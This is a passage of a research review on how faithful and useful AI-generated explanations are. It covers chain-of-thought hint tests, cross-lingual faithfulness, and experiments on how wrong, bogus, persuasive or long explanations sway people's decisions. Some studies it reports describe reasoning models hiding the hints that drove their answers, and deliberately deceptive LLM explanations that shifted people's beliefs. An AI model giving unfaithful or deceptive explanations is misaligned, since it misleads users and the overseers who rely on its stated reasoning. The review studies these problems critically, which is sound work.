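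Veldanda's main result is that explanations differed significantly on all eight measures, including length, sentiment and reading level. This is weaker than it sounds, because the test only checked whether the differences were larger than zero, whichever group they favoured, and almost any two texts differ in length by a few words. Comparing two names from the same group would have shown how much of the difference is ordinary variation.

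The analysis of direction is more informative, and only 4 of its 25 comparisons were significant. Explanations about women were on average 17.3 words longer than those about men. Explanations about Muslims contained about 1.5 fewer distinct reasons than those about Christians, although this result comes from only eight scenarios. Explanations did not differ significantly by race. The extreme cases may be the most worrying finding. Qwen3 32B sometimes wrote fewer than ten words about one person and several detailed paragraphs about the other.

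The names in these prompts belonged to the people being judged, but other studies vary who is asking. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite exam questions from Standard American English into African American English. All seven models they tested gave simpler explanations to the rewritten questions. The difference ranged from 4.6 to 11.2 points on the Flesch scale, which runs from 0 to 100 and rates texts with short sentences and words as easier.

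Simpler explanations can be better, but these came with less accurate answers. GPT-4's accuracy on social science questions fell from 85.3% to 71.1%, so people who received the more readable explanations would have gotten wrong answers about twice as often. Some of the drop may come from the rewriting, although native speakers rated its realism at about 8 out of 10. The models are also old now.

The evidence on education is less direct. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) found that three language models gave less accurate and less truthful answers to users with less education, weaker English or origins outside the United States. The study did not measure whether the explanations were also worse.

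Many organisations serve customers in one language and review their cases in another. *Lost in Interpretation* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank customer who writes in Hindi that money has left their account but hasn't arrived. A model sometimes summarises this in English as a failed transaction, which would send the support team looking for the wrong problem.

Banerjee and colleagues tested what happens to faithfulness in this situation. Two language models each had to give an answer, copy out the passages that supported it and write an explanation, either in the language of the input or in English. The researchers scored the copied passages with two deletion tests:

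- Comprehensiveness is the share of cases in which hiding the passages changes the model's answer. A high score suggests that the answer depended on them.
- Sufficiency is the share of cases in which the model gives the same answer when it sees only those passages.

When one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, judged whether one Hindi sentence followed from another, switching its explanations from Hindi to English lowered comprehensiveness from 0.719 to 0.461 and raised sufficiency from 0.253 to 0.387. The cited passages supported the answer better on their own, but the answer depended on them less. In the worst case across all tasks and languages, comprehensiveness fell by a factor of 5.7. Accuracy never changed by more than a percentage point, so someone who checked only the answers would not have noticed the difference.

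The passages given with English explanations often overlapped more with those that human annotators had chosen, and people tended to find such passages more plausible. An English-speaking reviewer may therefore see evidence that is more convincing but less faithful than what the customer would see. The pattern has exceptions. For example, with Chinese inputs on the same task, Qwen's overlap with the human choices also fell. The test cases were machine translations, and both models were small.

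### Whether stated reasoning drives the answer

Many language models now write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This seems to be the most direct explanation available, because the text comes first and could shape the answer. Researchers have two main ways to test whether it does.

One way to test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful is to add a hint to the question, such as a remark that a particular option is correct. If the hint changes the model's answer, the reasoning should mention it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that a 2025 Anthropic study found that reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often didn't mention the hint, with rates as low as 25% for some kinds of hint. Both models date from early 2025, and the rates for current models may be quite different.

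Final answers may be even less faithful than the reasoning behind them. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* also reports a keyword search in which 87.5% of the reasoning acknowledged the hint but only 28.6% of the final answers did. A keyword search is crude, because it can count a mention of the hint even when the text doesn't indicate that the hint affected the answer. But the gap is large, and many people read only the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier research that also suggests reasoning drafts may be more faithful than the visible output.

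The other test is to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave four small language models the same multiple-choice questions in eight languages. After a model wrote its reasoning, they replaced one word with its opposite and measured how much the probability of the original answer fell. On questions that mainly test knowledge, the change affected 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba, a language with far less text for models to learn from.

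Resck and colleagues suggest that a model relies on its written reasoning when it can't simply recall the answer, and that the reasoning makes little difference in English because the model often can. If they are right, the difference between the languages should be smaller for maths and logic questions, where a model has to work out the answer in any language. The results roughly fit this. Among knowledge questions with a valid response in both languages, the altered word changed the answer only in Yoruba 80 times and only in English 9 times. For maths and logic, the figures were 73 and 40. These results call for caution because the models produced valid responses to 97% of the English questions but only 35% of the Yoruba ones, so the Yoruba results come from an unusual subset.

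Reasoning that drives the answer is worth reading for the person who has to decide, since an error in the reasoning may well mean an error in the answer. But the models' reasoning was most faithful in this sense where their knowledge was weakest. An English speaker could get a correct answer along with reasoning that had almost no effect on it.

The gap between languages is sometimes reversed. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) used a small classifier to read from a model's internal activity whether it treated a maths problem as solvable, and compared the result with the model's written verdict. In the Gemma and Qwen models, the two agreed more often in underrepresented languages than in English. In Llama-3.1-8B, they agreed most often in English and least often in Greek.

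The two tests can also produce opposite results for the same reasoning. Resck and colleagues point out that a chain of thought can determine an answer without mentioning the hint that influenced it. In this report's terms, such reasoning is faithful but incomplete. A percentage for "faithfulness" therefore means little without a description of the test.

### Well-written narratives and the decisions they support

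None of these scores measures how well an explanation reads. Researchers often use another language model to judge that. In one such procedure, G-Eval, the model receives a definition of a quality such as coherence, follows a list of evaluation steps and returns a score. The method is inexpensive and can handle thousands of texts, but scoring models tend to give higher scores to longer texts and to texts from their own model family. A high score also doesn't guarantee that the text helps anyone make a decision.

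*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether narrative explanations written by a language model improved performance on five tasks. It used the best-performing setup from earlier work by members of the team, in which language models turned SHAP scores into narrative explanations of energy forecasts. The best of those explanations earned between 4 and 5 out of 5 for plausibility, coherence and comprehensibility.

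Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, served as the readers in place of people. The same two models had written the narratives.

The forecasts were for the weekly electricity use of one household near Paris. For each of 60 weeks, the readers saw the forecast and the figures it was based on, mainly the household's consumption in the previous seven weeks. In every comparison below, they also saw the SHAP scores, so only the narrative differed. They made 2,730 judgments in total.

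| Task | Correct without narrative | Correct with narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how large the forecast's error is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same, with a control narrative from another week (45.8% correct) | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast moves when three inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after seeing five solved examples, with or without narratives | 36.4% | 40.5% |
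| Recognise a sound forecast as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise a forecast from corrupted inputs as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

The last two rows belong to a single task. In the first four rows, the narratives made no significant difference to accuracy, but they may still have had an effect. For the first task, the 95% confidence interval puts the odds of a correct answer with the narrative at about 0.5 to 1.5 times the odds without it, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Still, decision theory would predict a null result, because the narratives restated numbers that the readers already had, and both readers could handle numbers.

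Lukassen and colleagues also report that narratives inflate readers' stated confidence, measured on a scale from 1 to 5, but the evidence is weaker than their summary suggests. In the first task, adding SHAP scores and accuracy figures to the bare inputs raised average confidence from 3.33 to 3.81. Adding the narrative raised it to 3.92, but that further increase wasn't significant. Narratives didn't significantly change confidence in the third and fourth tasks either. The clearest effect is in the second task, where confidence went from 3.81 without a narrative to 3.95 with one.

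That task included a placebic control, a narrative written for a different week and therefore irrelevant to the forecast. Confidence with placebic narratives was 3.90. The researchers conclude that the presence of text raises confidence regardless of its content. They may be right, but the rise with placebic narratives was not quite significant (*p* = 0.051), and the lack of a significant difference between real and placebic narratives doesn't prove that they affect confidence equally.

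The result for corrupted forecasts is much stronger. The researchers altered the past consumption figures so that winter weeks looked low and summer weeks looked high, then ran the forecasting model and SHAP again. The new narratives faithfully described how the model had used these figures, and readers caught only half as many of the bad forecasts as they did without narratives. If we treat "reliable" as a decision to follow the forecast, we can measure readers' discrimination as the share of sound forecasts they accepted minus the share of corrupted ones. This was 0.25 without narratives (95% minus 70%) and 0.13 with them (98.3% minus 85%).

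The narratives could be faithful to the model and well written and still make a bad forecast look normal. Lukassen and colleagues had thought a language model might flag implausibly low winter consumption, but the narratives presented the figures as if they made sense. The researchers aren't sure why, but suggest the prompt may have focused the model too narrowly on the SHAP scores. They recommend showing a separate warning about unusual inputs before the narrative. The study covers one household and one way of corrupting the data, so other kinds of bad input might be easier or harder to catch.

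All of these findings are limited by the use of language models as readers. GPT-4o's stated confidence may not behave like a person's feeling of certainty, and a language model doesn't get tired and start skimming. Lukassen and colleagues expect that people would be even more susceptible to fluent prose. That is plausible, but people may also gain more from prose explanations, because someone who can't interpret a SHAP score learns something from a sentence that explains it.

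## Experiments in which the explanation is wrong

Several research teams have deliberately given people wrong explanations and recorded what they did with the advice. In these experiments, the recommendation and the explanation can each be right or wrong. The table shows what a well-informed person would do for each combination.

| | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation right | Follow it | Follow it, but for other reasons |
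| Recommendation wrong | Reject it, perhaps because the true details in the explanation don't fit the case | Reject it, perhaps because the mistake in the explanation is a warning |

People can't see which row they are in. They see the explanation and may not notice a mistake in it. A mistake is a good reason to doubt the advice if wrong explanations usually come with wrong recommendations, but not if the two are unrelated. If the AI's advice is always right, the best policy is to ignore the explanation.

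Someone who rejects a correct recommendation because its explanation is wrong may have reasoned well, but the discrimination measure still counts the decision as a mistake.

### Identifying birds

Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested all four combinations of a right or wrong AI answer with a right or wrong explanation. They recruited 136 people, many of them through birding and conservation groups, and asked each to identify 12 birds from photographs. Participants first named each species without the AI, then saw its answer with an explanation and answered again. Each person saw three birds for each combination, so the AI identified six of the 12 correctly.

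Some participants received a sentence describing the bird's colours and markings. The others received the three photographs that software had rated most similar to the bird. The researchers counted an explanation as correct if it fitted the species the AI had named, even when the AI had named the wrong one. A "correct" explanation of a wrong answer might therefore be three photographs of the wrong species. An "incorrect" one could show the true species, as when the AI mistook a Tennessee Warbler for an Orange-crowned Warbler but all three photographs showed Tennessee Warblers. "Fitting" and "ill-fitting" are clearer terms for these explanations.

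A short identification test split participants into 83 experts, who averaged 84%, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%. The table shows how often each group named the right species in the main task. The figures for people alone are the final scores minus the reported gains.

| Group | Explanation | Alone | With the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | Sentence | 6.3% | 45.8% |
| Non-experts | Photographs | 8.3% | 43.0% |
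| Experts | Sentence | 48.2% | 56.9% |
| Experts | Photographs | 45.8% | 55.4% |

Non-experts could hardly do the task without help, and anyone who followed all the advice would have scored 50%. They scored 49.3% with fitting photographs but only 36.7% with ill-fitting ones. The gap was smaller for sentences (48.8% and 42.9%). When a non-expert's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, fitting photographs made the person 26 percentage points more likely to switch to the right answer. For sentences, the difference was only 3 points and was not significant.

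Good explanations may have made non-experts more willing to follow any advice, rather than better at recognising good advice. Morrison and colleagues measured resistance to wrong advice only in cases where the person's first answer had been right. The 25 non-experts who saw photographs gave about 25 right first answers between them, and the AI was wrong about half the birds, so this measure is based on roughly a dozen decisions.

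There is more evidence for experts, and it is surprising. When an expert's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, the expert kept the right answer 57% of the time with ill-fitting photographs but only 29% of the time with fitting ones. Fitting photographs also made experts 16 percentage points more likely to switch when the AI was right and they were wrong, though the evidence for this is weak (*p* = 0.10). Discrimination calculated from these cases alone was 0.12 lower with fitting photographs (a gain of 0.16 minus a loss of 0.28).

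The explanations that the researchers labelled correct seem to have made experts worse at telling right advice from wrong. This is probably because three photographs of one species look like strong support for the AI's answer, even when that answer is wrong. The photographs in explanations labelled incorrect often showed a mixture of species, which makes the AI look uncertain. Written explanations had no such effect on experts.

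Experts working with the AI still did better than experts alone or the AI alone. Their accuracy also gives a lower limit on their overall discrimination. In a yes-or-no task with an AI that is right half the time, discrimination is twice the accuracy minus one. With many species to choose from, a person can reject a wrong answer and still name the wrong bird, so the same calculation gives only a minimum. For experts, this minimum is 0.14 with sentences and 0.11 with photographs.

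These results depend on an AI that was wrong far more often than usual. The researchers picked the birds from 1,864 photographs, of which the model had correctly identified 1,609 (86%). On the full set, experts who sometimes rejected correct advice might well have done worse than people who always followed the AI's advice.

Morrison and colleagues also varied how assertive the explanations sounded. Some contained words such as "definitely", others contained "might be", and others contained neither. The wording had no significant effect on whether people followed right advice or resisted wrong advice. When asked about their preferences, though, 31 participants said the tone should depend on how confident the AI was.

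Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, reanalysed the same 136-person study and added participants' cognitive style (whether they take in words or pictures more easily). They report that the effect of cognitive style on decisions depended on the kind of explanation. Because the participants are the same, this paper doesn't independently confirm the earlier results.

### Wrong reasons for right answers

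People may also learn from an explanation, so a wrong one could still do harm after they stop using the AI. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Don't Be Fooled* by asking 160 people to classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Each participant had one of four kinds of support for the first 12 buildings and none for the last six. Participants then described each style in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions against a list of correct features.

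The advice came from GPT-4o and was always right. Wrong explanations mentioned features that were visible in the picture but belonged to a different style from the one the AI had named. Participants couldn't spot the mistake just by looking at the building, but they could find it by opening a description of the three styles, which was available for all 12 buildings.

| Support (40 people each) | Accuracy during the task | Accuracy afterwards, alone | Score for descriptions |
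|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Advice with correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Advice with wrong explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

During the task, people with wrong explanations did significantly worse than people with correct ones, but not significantly worse than people with advice alone. Because the advice was always right, accuracy depended only on how much of it people followed, and the study can't measure how well they tell right advice from wrong.

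Spitzer and colleagues use the term "misinformation effect" for the harm that wrong explanations cause. The term comes from memory research, where false information about an event can distort how people later remember it. According to the paper's abstract, the effect impaired people's ability to do the task themselves.

The evidence that wrong explanations lower people's later accuracy is thin. The researchers had preregistered that hypothesis, and the data didn't support it. The 9-point difference between correct and wrong explanations was not significant (*p* = 0.085), and people with wrong explanations still did better than people who had received no AI support. The paper also points to the large fall in accuracy once the AI was gone, but that fall was almost the same with wrong explanations (22.7 points) as with advice alone (22.5). Most of it probably happened because people could no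 longer copy right answers.

The written descriptions are better evidence of harm. People who had read wrong explanations described the styles less accurately than people who had received only the advice (*p* = 0.046 after correction for multiple comparisons). They did not score significantly below the group with correct explanations or the group without AI, so even this result is fragile. It is still plausible, because a person who reads that an Art Deco feature is typical of Art Nouveau learns something false about both styles, even if they pick the right label while the AI supplies it.

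Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Explanations considered harmful*, also paired right advice with bad reasons, but their participants could in principle check the answers. They gave 19 logic puzzles to 22 master's students in artificial intelligence, with answers and explanations from a simulated version of ChatGPT. In one puzzle, the students had to pick the word that didn't belong in a list. The right answer was "flowers", because the other words were names of flowers. The simulated AI also picked "flowers", but explained that the other words were colours.

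The AI was right on 13 puzzles, seven with correct explanations and six with misleading ones. On those 13, students were significantly more accurate when the explanation was correct. The effect was large. A randomly chosen accuracy score from the puzzles with correct explanations would be higher than one from the puzzles with misleading explanations about 79% of the time. The puzzles with misleading explanations were easier, so the true effect may be larger. The study had no condition with advice alone, so the difference may have arisen because correct explanations helped, misleading ones did harm, or both.

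Cabitza and colleagues call this the "XAI (explainable AI) halo effect", in which a bad explanation makes people distrust good advice. They contrast it with the "white-box paradox", in which a convincing explanation makes people accept bad advice. They suggest that students didn't check the answer because they were satisfied with the explanation. But the answer was right, so students who accepted it without checking would have got the puzzle right. It seems more likely that at least some students noticed that something was wrong and then talked themselves out of the right answer.

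The researchers' main evidence that students noticed nothing is that confidence was not significantly lower with misleading explanations (*p* = 0.086), but a study with 22 people can't rule out a real drop. They also report that misleading explanations harmed students with low accuracy more than those with high accuracy, but that comparison used only the top and bottom quarters of the class, about five or six students each.

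### Explanations from another model, or from none

Shafti, Derks and colleagues (2022), in *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations*, made explanations unfaithful by swapping them between two models. The wrong explanations in the experiments described so far contained a visible or checkable mistake.

The 167 participants, recruited online, predicted the final grades of Portuguese school students from facts such as absences and parents' jobs. The researchers trained a good model, with a typical error of 2.9 grade points, and a poor one, with a typical error of 4.1, and explained both with LIME. They called an explanation "good" if it came from the model that had made the prediction and "poor" if it came from the other model. Participants practised on 30 students with feedback, then predicted the grades of 30 more, each before and after seeing the AI's prediction.

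With the good AI, people's final predictions were more accurate when they saw its own explanations than when they saw the poor AI's explanations or none. With the poor AI, people also predicted more accurately when they saw its own explanations than when they saw the good AI's, but no more accurately than with no explanation, so a faithful explanation apparently helps little when the AI's prediction is poor.

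Shafti and colleagues also measured how far people moved from their first prediction. With the poor AI, people moved less when it gave borrowed explanations than when it gave its own or none. With the good AI, people moved more without an explanation than with a good one, yet ended up less accurate. Good explanations may have helped them make smaller but better adjustments. In their discussion, however, the researchers write that an explanation of any quality made people move further towards the good AI. Their results section, which is the better guide, contradicts this.

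"Poor" is an odd label here because the poor AI's borrowed explanations faithfully described a better model. They might have drawn attention to features that do predict grades, but if so, that didn't help. People may have been confused by reasons that didn't match the number beside them.

The study also has a statistical problem, because Shafti and colleagues averaged the participants' answers for each student and compared those averages. This treats the students as the sample, although different participants saw different kinds of explanation. Each combination of AI and explanation had fewer than 30 participants, so a few who were unusually good at predicting grades could lower their group's error on nearly every student and produce a statistically significant difference. Discrimination doesn't apply to this study, because a predicted grade is closer to or further from the actual grade rather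 than right or wrong.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, went further and used explanations with no model behind them. They asked 80 people to judge whether old Eurovision songs had come first or last, and then revealed the predictions of a fictitious AI called ABBA-cadabra. The study's software picked predictions that disagreed with each person on about half the songs and were right on half. For one of the two groups, ChatGPT wrote an explanation for each prediction based on a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. The researchers call these "bogus explanations".

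People who saw bogus explanations were less likely to follow the AI's suggestions and more critical of its performance, yet they reported trusting it more. An experimenter who had only asked about trust would have concluded that the explanations worked. Only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire, so this contrast needs to be tested with more people.

For this study we can estimate discrimination, again as twice the final accuracy minus one. Before they saw the AI, people in the group with explanations got 70% right and people in the group without got 63%. Both averages dropped very slightly afterwards, so discrimination was just under 0.40 with bogus explanations and just under 0.26 without.

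But the explanations can't have caused this gap, because it existed before anyone saw them. By chance, the group with explanations had also spent longer on their first answers. More careful people with better first answers have good reason to stick to them, which could also explain why this group followed the AI less. Spillner and colleagues had also made some explanations easy to doubt. They had told participants that the AI used only the artist's name, the country and the lyrics, but these explanations praised the singer's delivery.

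### Convincing falsehoods

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to fact-check claims using either a language model's explanations or search results. People with explanations were faster than those with search results and about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Showing them arguments both for and against each claim reduced this over-reliance, but they still did no better than with search results.

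In these cases the explanation supported the wrong verdict, and little on the screen contradicted it. People with search results could at least compare other sources. The models that Si and colleagues used are now more than three years old. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but people aren't necessarily better at spotting the ones that remain, and rarer mistakes may be harder to catch.

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest later experiment, a randomised trial in which deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. According to MIT Media Lab's project summary, *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), deceptive reasoning also made people believe false information more than they did without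 AI. The trial used deliberately deceptive explanations, whereas Si and colleagues (2023) studied a model's ordinary mistakes, so it isn't a replication of their result.

According to an abstract that beSpacific reposted as *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, people in the trial found deceptive explanations less credible when they were logically invalid, meaning that the stated reason had no bearing on whether the claim was true. Neither a habit of careful reflection nor distrust of AI reliably protected people from being misled.

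### Why the results conflict

Wrong explanations made people reject right advice in some of these experiments and accept wrong advice in others, and sometimes they had little effect. Much of this variation probably depends on whether people could see the mistake. Non-experts reacted strongly to three photographs of different-looking birds, a mismatch anyone can notice, but barely reacted to a false detail in a sentence about plumage, which is easier to miss. Morrison and colleagues caution against comparing the two formats directly, since they contain different information, but the architecture study also fits this pattern. People couldn't see its mistakes by looking only at the building, and they followed nearly as much advice with wrong explanations as with none.

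But noticing that an explanation is bad improves people's decisions only if they also have some idea of what that implies about the advice. The non-experts who noticed odd photographs rejected correct answers because of them.

Expertise gives people a way to judge the AI's advice without relying on its explanation. In the bird study, experts kept their own correct answers more often than non-experts did, but consistent photographs of the wrong species still persuaded many experts. People with less skill also lose more by rejecting correct advice, because they are unlikely to find the answer themselves. This may partly explain why misleading explanations hurt the weaker students more.

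The experiments also differ in what a wrong explanation implied about the AI's advice. The table shows how often the advice was right in each case, counting Spillner's bogus explanations as wrong.

| Experiment | AI right when the explanation was right | AI right when the explanation was wrong | Did one person see both kinds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morrison and colleagues (birds) | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | Yes |
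| Cabitza and colleagues (puzzles) | 7 of 7 | 6 of 12 | Yes |
| Spitzer and colleagues (buildings) | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | No |
| Spillner and colleagues (songs) | None shown | 5 of 10 | No |

Distrusting answers with bad explanations was sensible in the puzzle study. A student who could spot every misleading explanation should have accepted the seven answers without one immediately and worked through the other 12 puzzles carefully. The same distrust was pointless in the bird study, where bad explanations came with right and wrong answers equally often, and it could only do harm in the architecture study. Participants could not know in advance whether distrust would help. Some of the apparent conflict between findings about human behaviour therefore comes from differences in which behaviour each experiment rewarded.

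Wrong explanations were also very common. They made up half of those in the bird study and 12 of 19 in the puzzle study, and some people in the other experiments saw only wrong ones. This gave people far more chances to become suspicious than a real system whose explanations are usually good. Cabitza and colleagues came closest to such a system by starting with nine right answers in a row to build trust. But only seven explanations in the whole study were correct, so at least two of those nine answers came with misleading explanations. None of these four experiments shows how people respond to their first bad explanation after a long run of good ones.

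## Experiments on clarity, detail, length and persuasiveness

An explanation with no mistakes can still mislead people, because readers tend to fill in what it leaves out. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues studied this with 200 people in the United Kingdom, 79% of whom said they knew little or nothing about machine learning.

Participants saw predictions of whether someone was at high or low risk of a chronic disease, based on measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). The predictions came from two models that are simple enough to inspect directly, so the researchers could be sure that every explanation was faithful. They used four kinds:

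- a bar chart of how much the model relies on each measurement overall
- a map of how one person's prediction changes as two of the measurements vary
- a sentence naming a change that would have reversed the prediction, such as a lower glucose level and BMI
- the model itself, as an equation or a tree diagram

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. One was about something the explanation showed, and the other was about something relevant that it left out, so the right answer to the second was always "cannot infer". For example, one statement was that increasing BMI and insulin would raise the predicted risk, but the bar chart doesn't show whether a high BMI raises or lowers it.

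| Explanation | Correct about what it showed | Correct about what it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Map of two measurements | 85% | about 24% |
| Bar chart of importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Sentence naming a change | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

Xuan and colleagues report the 39%, and the approximate figures come from their regression results. Random guessing among the three options would get a third right, so with three of the four explanations, people did worse than chance on questions about the missing information. They chose "cannot infer" on an average of about 1.9 of the eight questions, although it was the right answer to four.

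People who answered correctly were more confident than those who answered incorrectly on questions about what the explanation showed, but less confident on questions about what it left out. The latter difference was significant for the bar chart and the model itself. People who did well on the first type of question still made mistakes on the second.

Some of these mistakes may come from general knowledge rather than misreading. Many people know that a high BMI is linked to diabetes, so they could reasonably believe the statement about BMI even though the chart doesn't support it. Xuan and colleagues also conclude that explanations which are easier to understand are more misleading, but the evidence for this is thin. Participants found the model itself hard to understand but misread it about as often as the two charts, and only the sentence naming a change had a clearly different rate of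 misreading.

The participants made no decisions, so the study can't show whether misreadings lead to bad ones. In the agent experiment by Hossain and colleagues, where reviewers did make decisions, adding the missing facts to an approval request improved their discrimination. But reviewers needed those facts, and longer explanations often don't add information that people need.

### Length and confidence

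*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in the same answers. A model's confidence was the probability it assigned to its answer, which users don't normally see. People's confidence was measured after they read the question, the answer and the model's explanation. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o (the smaller "mini" version, according to the methods section) answered trivia questions.

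The researchers measured calibration by sorting answers into groups with similar stated confidence. Within each group *B*, they took the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and then they averaged the gaps:

calibration error = Σ ( |*B*| / *N* ) × | confidence(*B*) − accuracy(*B*) |,

where |*B*| is the number of answers in the group and *N* is the total. For all three models, this error was much larger for people than for the model. Among people who judged GPT-3.5's answers it was about 0.29, whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic. On the multiple-choice questions, most of the error was overconfidence in the AI. Steyvers and colleagues call the difference between people's error and the model's the calibration gap.

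They also measured what they call the discrimination gap, using the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence ratings distinguish right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 means that they separate them perfectly.

| Model | Model's own confidence | Confidence of people who read its explanations |
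|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models therefore had useful information about which of their answers were likely to be wrong, and very little of it reached the reader.

Some of the overconfidence probably comes from the choice of questions. The researchers picked questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. People who expect a chatbot to be right most of the time would be overconfident on these questions, even if that expectation is reasonable in ordinary use. The discrimination gap is harder to explain this way, because people who believe chatbots are generally reliable can still rate some answers higher than others.

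A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length and wording of the explanations. Each began by saying that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of its answer, regardless of its actual confidence. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had 24 to 34. The shortest responses gave only the answer and the level of certainty, in about nine words.

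People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones, and least confident when they saw no reasons. But long explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The chance of rating a right answer above a wrong one was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, and the data favoured no difference over some difference by about four to one. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people read the explanations superficially and took length as a sign of quality.

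Steyvers and colleagues also offer an untested hypothesis about why models write this way. Developers train models on people's choices between alternative answers, and people tend to prefer longer and more detailed ones. This training may therefore reward convincing explanations even when there is good reason to doubt the answer.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

The stated level of certainty strongly affected people's confidence in the answers from every model. In the bird study by Morrison and colleagues, words such as "definitely" and "might be" made no significant difference to whether people followed the advice. These results don't necessarily conflict, because people can become less confident in an answer and still follow it if they have nothing better. The birders also had a photograph to judge for themselves, whereas few participants in the later study knew enough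 to answer the exam questions.

If people respond to the wording of explanations, a model could word them to show how reliable its answers are likely to be. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of this from their existing data. Different people had seen differently worded explanations for the same question, so the researchers kept only the responses where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. Both the calibration gap and the discrimination gap were smaller in this subset than with the models' default explanations. The evidence for the smaller discrimination gap was strong for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and moderate for PaLM 2.

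This result is promising, but it comes from people who saw wording that was often misleading. People who used a system with consistently honest wording might learn to pay more attention to the wording, or they might start to ignore it, as people often do with warnings they see every day.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants judge the AI's answers, but it didn't make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. In 82% of cases they chose the same answer as the AI. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions. Their accuracy didn't improve because, even when they suspected that an answer was wrong, they didn't know which of the others was right. In real life they could often look the answer up or ask someone, so knowing which answers to doubt would be valuable.

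All three models are now old, and current models may convey their uncertainty better or worse. Later related experiments with GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 measured how people used the models' advice rather than the gap between people's confidence and the model's.

### Persuasive explanations

Explanations can be convincing without being informative for reasons other than length. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) varied how persuasively the explanations were written. They reused the income task from the experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, which three of them had worked on, and also used a task about whether students would pass a course.

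All 320 participants saw predictions from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. One group saw only the prediction. The others also saw an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. The explanations were of similar length and difficulty, but the extreme ones contained exaggerated and manipulative language, so the explanations differed in more than the strength of their arguments. After each of 20 decisions, participants learned whether they had been right.

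The researchers had preregistered predictions that more persuasive explanations would lower accuracy, increase reliance and weaken the link between confidence and accuracy. The results gave little support to any of these. Neither accuracy nor its link with confidence differed reliably between the groups. People followed the AI more often when they saw explanations than when they saw the prediction alone, but the increase was significant only for neutral explanations. It was marginal for somewhat persuasive explanations and smaller still for extreme ones. Marusich and colleagues suggest that participants may have found the extreme explanations unconvincing.

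Because the AI was usually right, following it more often should have raised accuracy. To find out why it didn't, the researchers looked separately at right and wrong predictions. People in every group followed right predictions more often than wrong ones. But when people saw explanations, their reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as their reliance on right ones, and sometimes more. This suggests explanations made people less able to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

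That analysis was exploratory, and the flat accuracy does little to support it. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time, and explanations make people follow five percentage points more of both its right and its wrong advice. Accuracy would then rise by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 percentage points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. For accuracy to stay exactly the same, reliance on wrong advice would have to rise more than twice as much as reliance on right advice.

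Other exploratory results point in the same direction. Between 22% and 24% of people with persuasive explanations were more accurate than the AI, compared with 30% or 31% of those with neutral explanations or none, but the difference wasn't significant. People with extremely persuasive explanations also took longer to decide after the text had finished appearing. The researchers later had newer models write explanations from the same prompts, but didn't show these to participants. They found the new explanations similar enough to the originals that they don't expect different results.

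### Showing more of what lies behind the advice

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) provides clearer evidence on whether more information about the advice helps people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable. GPT-5.1 assessed each car once from its photographs, once from its specifications, and once from both. All participants saw the combined verdict. Some also saw the two separate verdicts, some a written explanation, and some both the separate verdicts and an explanation for each verdict.

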